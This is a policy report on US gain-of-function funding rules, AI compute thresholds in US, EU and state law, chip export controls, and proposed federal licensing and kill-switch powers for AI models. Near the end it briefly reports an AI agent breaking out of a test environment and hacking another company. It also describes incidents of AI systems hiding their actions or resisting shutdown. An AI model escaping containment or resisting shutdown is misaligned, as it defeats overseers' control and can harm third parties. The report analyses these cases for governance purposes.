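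Reviewers then saw only four projects in seven years, by Epstein's count. Two went ahead with changes, one received money only for its less dangerous parts, and HHS rejected one. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the term. If that doesn't explain the gap, most of the research the framework was written for never reached the reviewers.

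In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that replaced both the dual-use policies and the 2017 framework. Epstein criticises it for dropping an important safeguard in the earlier frameworks, which barred scientists from creating a pandemic pathogen unless it was a credible source of a future outbreak in its own right. Without that test, a laboratory might create a threat that would not otherwise exist.

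### The May 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. Two days later, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would accept no new applications for such work. In June, it began terminating projects in "countries of concern" or in places with inadequate oversight, and suspending the rest.

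The order's definition covers experiments that aim at one of seven outcomes and could cause significant societal consequences. The outcomes came from the older dual-use policies, which in 2012 had applied them to only 15 agents and toxins. Without that list, the order had to rely on the societal-consequences criterion to separate dangerous work from ordinary microbiology. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* notes that earlier policies for institutional reviewers had not included this criterion. *Discerning dangerous gain of function* reports that both researchers and NIH's own policy office had trouble applying the definition consistently.

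By July 2025 NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. In a letter to the White House, NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Twelve of the tuberculosis awards fell under a clause on making an organism resistant to treatment. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some were designed to weaken the bacterium. An official who reads the clause literally can object to any experiment that produces a resistant strain, even one meant to show how doctors might overcome resistance already found in patients.

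Treatment Action Group wanted the money restored, so its description of the science is partisan. But it cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had overruled NIH's experts, who had read the same definition, and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics. Nobody has yet measured that loss as Dias and colleagues measured the loss caused by the select agent rules.

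### How lists and categories fail

Lists of pathogens go out of date as new threats emerge. In February 2013 HHS published a framework for experiments on H5N1 bird flu. Within weeks Chinese authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9, and by August HHS had extended the framework to cover it. Lists can also miss parts of the organisms they name. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the select agent rules cover whole viral genomes but leave out shorter sequences of concern, a gap that matters for screening DNA orders.

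A category can cover a hazard that nobody has yet named, but its reach depends on who applies it. In Diver's terms, a list is prone to misspecification and a category to misapplication. The 2017 definition produced four reviews in seven years, while the 2025 definition led to more than 40 suspensions in under three months. The wording had changed, but so had NIH's incentives. NIH had good reason to read the 2017 definition narrowly, since a broad reading would have delayed its own grants. In 2025 it was carrying out a presidential order to stop dangerous work.

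The 2012 policy applied extra scrutiny only to experiments that involved both a listed agent and a listed effect. Epstein notes that it would have covered the H5N1 ferret experiments. Requiring both leaves officials less room to extend a rule to ordinary research, but the rule still misses any organism not on the list.

### The policy in force in late 2026

The replacement for the 2024 policy came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal funding for the seven outcomes where they could have significant negative societal consequences. The select agent rules remain in force. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

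Deciding whether the ban covers an experiment may require a difficult judgement, because a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, expects it to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

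The penalties make that worry plausible. A scientist who fails to recognise and report prohibited work can lose current funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. There is no similar penalty for being too cautious, so a researcher with a borderline idea has a strong reason to choose another project.

The new review process addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework, under which nobody routinely checked the projects that were never sent for review. Scientists must now state in writing whether their work might meet the definition, and a panel at their institution helps them assess possible cases. A single national board then advises the funding agency, if practicable within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security. The board may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists declared that the definition did not apply. The policy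 calls the board "independent", but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects paused until the board exists and agencies have issued guidance. One passage sets the deadline for that guidance at 120 days (November 17, 2026), and another sets it at 180 days (January 16, 2027). In September 2026, 40 projects were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis.

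## Compute thresholds in US and EU law

NIH's leadership and its own experts disagreed about which projects a description of dangerous experiments covered. For the most powerful AI models, lawmakers have mostly used a numerical compute threshold instead of such a description. The US government set one by executive order in 2023, the European Union in its AI Act of 2024, and California, New York and Illinois in laws of 2025 and 2026.

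### Why regulators chose training compute

The main reason for using compute as a threshold is that it has tracked general ability. Heim and Koessler (2024) base their case in *Training Compute Thresholds* on scaling laws, the observed relationships between training compute and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data. As loss falls, performance on practical tasks tends to rise, and a more capable model can do more harm if misused.

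Training compute only loosely predicts a model's abilities, which in turn only loosely predict the danger it poses. Some abilities seem to improve suddenly rather than smoothly, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. The danger from a given ability also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

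Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. Large training runs need tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use. A regulator can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, during training, whereas a test for dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test. Outsiders can also check the figure, because a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Compute is also hard to game. A developer can adjust a model's benchmark score, but cutting compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model.

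Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for the final training run would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26. They described their assumptions as optimistic, and the figures leave out staff and earlier experiments. A threshold in that range exempts most startups and university laboratories without naming them.

### Estimating a model's compute

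For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the units of data a model processes, such as word fragments or letters of DNA. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. It then takes about four more operations per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those parameters count.

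The table applies the formula to three models. The state laws share one threshold, so they share a column.

| Model | Estimated compute | 2023 US order | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below 10^26 | Below 10^25 | Below 10^26 |
| General model, 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 | **Above 10^25** | Below 10^26 |
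| DNA model, 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | **Above 10^23**, the limit for biology | Below 10^25 | Below 10^26 |

The DNA model used the least compute of the three, but it is the only one the 2023 order would have covered, because it used 22 times the order's compute limit for biology. The 70-billion-parameter model would have exceeded the EU threshold if its developer had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion.

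A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take about a year to reach 10^26 operations. They would take longer in practice, because real training runs fall well short of full speed.

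### The limits and the duties

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security for the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
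| California | 10^26; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | As in California | Much as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | As in California | Much as in California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

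The 2023 order dealt almost entirely with information. Companies had to report what they had done to test and protect their models, but the order didn't require them to do either. Heim and Koessler thought few companies would want to report that they had done nothing.

The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that they will. The Act's duties are rather vague, so codes of practice fill in the details, and a provider that follows a code is presumed to comply with the Act. As adopted, the Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose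 models from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under the California, New York and Illinois laws, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and one whose group earned more than $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer". Only large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The states differ in their reporting deadlines and penalties, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while New York and Illinois can impose up to $3 million for repeat violations.

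New York's law originally had a wider scope. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states and finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Federal action could still override the state laws. In August 2026, KPMG thought it unclear whether the White House would challenge them under a December 2025 executive order.

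### An exact number with a broad reach

A compute threshold is exact, but it puts a model that people use mostly for office work in the same class as one that excels at finding software flaws. In Diver's terms, the threshold is transparent and accessible but weak on congruence, the fit between a rule and its purpose.

The breadth does little harm to legitimate users because the duties are light. None of these rules stops a vaccine researcher from asking a model a question, and none requires a developer to get official permission to release one. Illinois comes closest to requiring permission. From 2027, a large developer may not build, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Heim and Koessler recommend this kind of approach, in which crude triggers impose light, reversible duties and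 heavier duties require better evidence about the model.

Light duties also prevent little misuse directly. Their effect depends on what companies write in their frameworks and whether they follow them. The state laws are much more specific about the frameworks' content, which has to address "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is expert-level help with making or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, excludes information already public in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so the developer has to consider how much the model adds to what is already public, as well as whether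 the subject is dangerous.

The definition is much narrower for hacking than for weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight". On a plain reading, this excludes an attack in which a criminal directs the model step by step, however much damage it does, whereas the weapons clause covers someone who uses a model's advice to build a biological weapon. Changing the compute threshold would not close this gap in the state laws.

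### How many models cross the line

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler found that Inflection-2 was the only model on the EU market whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. By outside estimates, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps a handful of others also exceeded that figure. No developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 FLOP, and one biological model was estimated to be above the order's lower limit.

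The US and EU thresholds differed partly because they served different purposes. A threshold above every existing model focuses on systems whose abilities nobody has yet seen, while one set at the level of the current leading models also lets officials check what companies say about models already in use. A fixed threshold would not stay in either position for long, because training compute for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest training run grows tenfold roughly every 20 months.

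According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated by October 2025 that a few models had passed 10^26. An analysis quoted in Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* extrapolated that around 30 would pass it by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. KPMG still wrote in August 2026 that only a few companies and models might meet the tests. But if the projection is roughly right, a threshold meant for the most advanced systems will cover many ordinary ones within a few years.

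Cheaper chips add to the effect. The computing that a dollar buys from machine-learning chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years, so the $70 million cost of 10^26 operations would halve about as often. The $500 million revenue test spares small newcomers the heavier duties, but it doesn't stop older and weaker models at large companies from accumulating above the compute threshold.

### Ability that the number misses

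A fixed compute threshold can become too strict for some models and too lax for others. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations in 2026 may be more capable than one trained with more than that a few years earlier.

The most serious evidence against using training compute as a threshold concerns the capabilities models gain after the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that also relied on 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem before answering. It far outperformed earlier models in mathematics and coding, and improved further when given more computing power during use. A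 much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at the same tasks, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding.

Heim and Koessler knew that techniques applied after the main training run could improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. By that measure, the 70-billion-parameter model in the table could perform like one trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But they expected larger models to gain as well, so that the ranking would stay much the same and small models would not overtake whole generations of larger ones. The mini models are evidence against that forecast, at least for mathematics and code, and coding is the skill that matters most for cyberattacks. They don't show that an obscure group can do the same, because the company that made them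 was also training some of the largest models in the world.

Some laws also count training done after the main run. An explanatory recital in the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the making of synthetic training data, and the state laws include later modifications to a model. Heim and Koessler advised against this because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as the main run and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. By 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that later training made up 10% to 20% of the total. Even a share that large rarely changes whether a model crosses a threshold. If 20% of all training had come after the main run, the 405-billion-parameter model's total would rise from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 4.7 × 10^25, still less than half of 10^26. The ability gained from each operation has changed more than this share has. None of these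 laws counts the compute that a model uses while it answers.

A statute also has to specify how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a failed run that restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and whether a model that keeps learning after release is still "training". They also ask whether a small model should count if a large one discovered its design. States could answer differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would also have reason to choose the counting method that keeps them just below the threshold.

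Developers can also avoid the threshold through distillation, which uses a large model, or its answers, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models at a compute cost above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. The amended law uses the plain 10^26 test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026) describes. California's legislators likewise narrowed their bill to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to an analysis for the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). So a distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability without triggering duties under any of the three laws. In the EU, the compute used to generate the larger model's answers would count toward the threshold, though apparently not the compute used to train that model, and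 the Commission could still designate the smaller model.

### A first filter, or a test of the company

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether compute closely tracks risk and warned that the thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede much of this but reply that Hooker misjudged the thresholds' purpose and misdescribed the laws that use them. Like Schuett and colleagues, they want compute used only to pick out models for closer examination. A developer whose model proves harmless in tests could drop precautions it has already taken. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with American assessments of polluted sites, where officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then study the ecological risk in detail.

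This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a needless closer look is a fairly small burden. It works less well against the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since nobody takes a closer look at a model below the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can remedy this by designating models itself, but the state laws have no equivalent. CCIA, a technology industry group, makes a similar point about size tests in general, arguing that small developers can build models about as risky as those of large ones.

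Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They argue that the companies at the frontier change much more slowly than their methods, and that legislators can follow spending more easily than training techniques. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly, but it regulates drugs individually because a drug stays the same after it is made.

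Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to guard an important algorithm or vet its staff. It might also own a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, along with a much weaker model that does. Neither looks alarming alone, and a rule applied to each model separately could miss what they can do together.

A company test is broader than a compute threshold, since it can cover everything a firm does in advanced AI. It is also easier to administer, and it would cover the mini models that fell below 10^26. But it would miss some potential for misuse in biology, because Ball and Ramakrishnan leave specialised systems outside their proposal, and a small firm with a powerful DNA model would fall far below $1 billion. The sum can be lower. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover companies that spent at least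 $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

The state laws already apply part of the idea, since the frameworks they require must cover a company's security and its internal use of models. But they use a revenue test, where Ball and Ramakrishnan would use one based on spending. A laboratory with billions from investors but few customers could train a model with far more than 10^26 operations and avoid most of the duties under a revenue test, but a spending test would cover it.

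### What the thresholds mean for research groups

The general thresholds have little effect on academic and defensive research. Few universities could pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the laws give some protection to those that could. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, as well as Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption, but the revenue test would exempt most research bodies from the heavier duties. The EU AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

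Research groups more often adapt a model than build one. A security team that fine-tunes another developer's very large open-weight model probably stays outside the state laws, because KPMG describes a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much compute. Under the engrossed Illinois text, giving a third party access mainly to research, develop or evaluate the model doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can let biosecurity specialists test a model before it publishes the required report. The exemption covers only research *on* the model, so a laboratory that uses the model to design a vaccine would not qualify, although the only consequence is that the developer has to publish the report before giving it access.

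The 2023 order's biological limit was 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's price per operation. An ordinary research grant can cover that. They noted that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general models, so a low limit can cover many groups. They were also unsure that compute was the right measure, because there was little research on scaling laws in biology and data quality seemed to matter much more. Training on a small, well-chosen dataset could make a model more dangerous than a large training run on harmless sequences.

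The order would have required those groups to report their work and share any test results, a modest burden compared with the select agent rules, but it was revoked. Neither the EU threshold nor the state laws would reach the DNA model in the table, because it used too little compute and may also be too specialised to count as general-purpose. Defensive biology therefore faces no new paperwork, but compute thresholds currently do not cover the models built specifically to work with genetic sequences.

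California's law also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing.

### Changing the number

Since any fixed figure goes out of date, much depends on who can change it, and the answers differ:

- Under the 2023 order, the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical conditions and update them regularly, without going back to Congress.
- In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.
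- California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer.
- New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and KPMG lists updating the definitions among the tasks of a new office there.
- Under the engrossed Illinois text, the state's emergency management agency can recommend changes in a yearly report, the first of which is due by January 1, 2029.

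Illinois could therefore wait two years after its law takes effect for the first official advice on whether the 10^26 threshold still makes sense. If the projections hold, well over 30 models will have exceeded it by then. Faster procedures also carry a risk, because an agency that can change the threshold can widen the law without a vote.

It is also unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because models can then reach the same level of ability with less compute. But they also put that ability within reach of many more startups and universities, all of which a lower threshold would burden. Growing evidence that models above the threshold are harmless would be a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that adjusts itself, for instance by staying one order of magnitude below the largest model in existence. That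 would keep the group of covered models small, but the law would stop covering an ability once enough larger models existed, even if it was as dangerous as before.

LawAI, a legal research organisation, defends compute thresholds while accepting that they are especially likely to become obsolete. It argues that most things governments regulate vary gradually, and that legislators still set thresholds to keep laws proportionate.

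### Chip licences as compute rules for states

American export controls on AI chips also limit access to compute, but they depend on a chip's capacity and who will use it. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that sellers need a licence when the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (BIS, 2026). The bureau has both tightened and loosened its policy for granting licences. Baker McKenzie reports that in January 2026 it replaced its presumption against licensing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review under strict conditions.

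Until recently, a Chinese company could rent chips in another country instead of buying them. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from places such as China. The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is headquartered in the United States.

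By this measure the limit equals about 2,400 A100 chips. Running at full speed for a year, they would perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to pass the EU threshold and about a quarter of the state laws' threshold. Unlike a training threshold, which applies once someone builds a very large model, the chip limit applies even if the customer never trains one. A Chinese drug company that rents chips to look for antivirals faces the same limit as a Chinese AI laboratory, because the limit depends on where the customer is headquartered.

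## Licensing and powers to block a model

Chip licences control hardware, but since 2023 American legislators have also proposed licences for AI models, along with powers to stop a model's release or shut it down. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. They differ most in whether the developer must show that a model is safe enough to release or the government must show that it is too dangerous.

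### The licensing proposals of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke those licences. That September the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, announced a short framework for legislation. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023).

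The framework, which the Office of Senator Blumenthal published, covers companies that develop advanced general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get and keep a licence, a company would have to:

1. register with an independent oversight body and give it information about its models;
2. run programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents;
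3. accept audits by the oversight body.

The oversight body would decide who gets a licence, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The framework sets no pass mark for the tests and no deadline for a decision, and it has no appeal procedure or exemption for research.

The Hawley-Blumenthal framework does not specify whether a licence would cover a company or a model. The conditions concern a company's programmes, which suggests that a licensed company could release new models without seeking permission again. But *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the idea, refers to licences for models like GPT-4. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that legislators would have to define key elements before anyone could license AI firms properly.

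### Drugs and nuclear reactors

People who favour licensing often compare AI models with drugs. In the United States, a company must show through clinical trials that a new drug is safe and effective for a stated use before selling it. The regulator can refuse approval when the evidence is too weak, even if it doesn't know how the drug might do harm.

AI models are harder to test this way. A drug trial tests a fixed product against a particular disease, whereas people use a general model for thousands of purposes, and further training can change it. Drug law also has a separate procedure that lets researchers give unapproved drugs to trial volunteers. An AI licensing system would need a similar procedure to let vaccine researchers use a model before its general release.

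Nuclear power resembles advanced AI in that few companies can build the product and an accident could be disastrous. But a reactor can't be downloaded the way a model can, and the American regulator knows where each one is. The regulator approved no new reactors between 1978 and 2012. High construction costs and weak demand explain much of that gap, so the gap is poor evidence that licensing alone halts an industry.

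### A Senate bill with narrow criteria

The most detailed American plan for review before release is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity. A new office in the Commerce Department would have run the process:

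1. The office designs a standard test and measures a "baseline risk", meaning how well someone could create a biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat without such a model.
2. The developer tests its model before releasing it and sends in the results.
3. The office may then open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. It applies a published scoring guide to judge whether the developer has done enough to reduce the risks.
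4. If the remaining risk to national security is too high, the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce, may prohibit release and must explain why.
5. The developer may ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit.

With this baseline, the test measures *uplift*, which is how much a tool adds to what a person could already do with other tools. The bill also barred the office from requiring tests for any other kind of risk, so officials could not have held up a model because they disliked its politics or feared job losses. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

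The bill was less carefully drafted for defensive research. "Deploying" a model included giving anyone outside the developer access to it, with no exception for a biosecurity laboratory that wanted to use it early. A university that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model and shared the result would also have had to run the test.

### The FRONTIER Act

The House proposals of 2026 moved away from prior approval. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft with rules on transparency and audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its table of contents lists no section on emergency orders (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial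 Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

Seven weeks later the two members introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which did contain such a power. It requires large developers to register before they build or operate a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but registering means filing a form and paying a fee. The only licences in the bill are for the auditors who would assess the biggest companies.

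The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do but adds help with a "cyber weapon", which the June draft had left out. That would cover some human-directed attacks that the state laws miss. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so companies could face the same uncertainty about ordinary exploits that the Wassenaar controls caused.

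An order would go through two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before anyone had prepared a technical assessment. Unless the danger was too urgent, the developer would get a chance to fix the problem before the Secretary issued the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings of fact and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new findings.

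The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, although the hearing officer could be someone the Secretary had chosen. A federal district court in Washington could review a final order, but could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could examine a provisional order until a final one existed. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business under an order that no judge ever reviewed. The bill limits the damage by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts.

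The FRONTIER Act also lets the Secretary write a narrow order that applies only to particular users, purposes or means of access, or only while a stated safeguard is missing. For instance, the Secretary could stop a model from answering certain virology questions for the general public while letting vetted vaccine laboratories keep full access. The bill does not require the Secretary to choose the narrower order, and its emergency section has no exemption for research.

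Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only under the emergency section. That section might have ruled out the export licence that the Commerce Department imposed on two Claude models in June 2026, depending on the reason officials gave.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill with a different emergency power on the same day in July. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets a stricter condition, because the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine that an incident has occurred. The table compares the two House bills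 with the Senate bill of 2024.

| | Senate bill, 2024 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from the system |
| Ground for stopping a model | Tests show too much remaining weapons or cyber risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident, such as resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage |
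| Who decides | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Appeal | To the Secretary of Commerce | Hearing in the department, then a district court | Petition to the same Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Protection for research | Work inside the developer needs no review | Access for developing or evaluating a model is not "deployment", but an order can stop development too | Exempts purely academic and non-commercial services; structured tests don't count as incidents |

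The AI Kill Switch Act mainly addresses systems that escape control and only partly covers misuse. Most of the incidents it covers involve a system that hides what it is doing, resists shutdown or pursues a goal nobody gave it. A model that helped a terrorist make a pathogen would have done what its user asked, so the incident would count only if it caused enough harm and officials treated it as conduct "unintended by a developer or operator".

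How much computing it takes to reach the dollar threshold also depends on its price. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price halves, the same sum buys 2.9 × 10^26. Because the bill uses the prevailing price, an unchanged model could then drop out of its coverage. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could correct for this.

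The bill might not have covered its first real test case. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said this happened during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The bill excludes structured testing and covers companies that make the technology available to others, so a lawyer for OpenAI could have argued that it did not apply, at least to the unreleased model. The government would have replied that a test is no longer controlled once it reaches another company's computers. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem because its orders can cover development and internal use.

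### The Senate draft and Anthropic's bill

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would come closer to licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Under the bill, developers of the most capable models would owe a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

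The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. Cruz said the work concerned biological and nuclear threats, which would make the grounds for blocking a model fairly narrow. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts who would verify and test the models. If the law made that testing compulsory before release, it would come close to requiring a licence.

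Anthropic circulated a bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Politico published the bill in October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers better than the FRONTIER Act does, but it would give the government less time to act when a model was about to be released.

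### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of that month. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. In the Senate, Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

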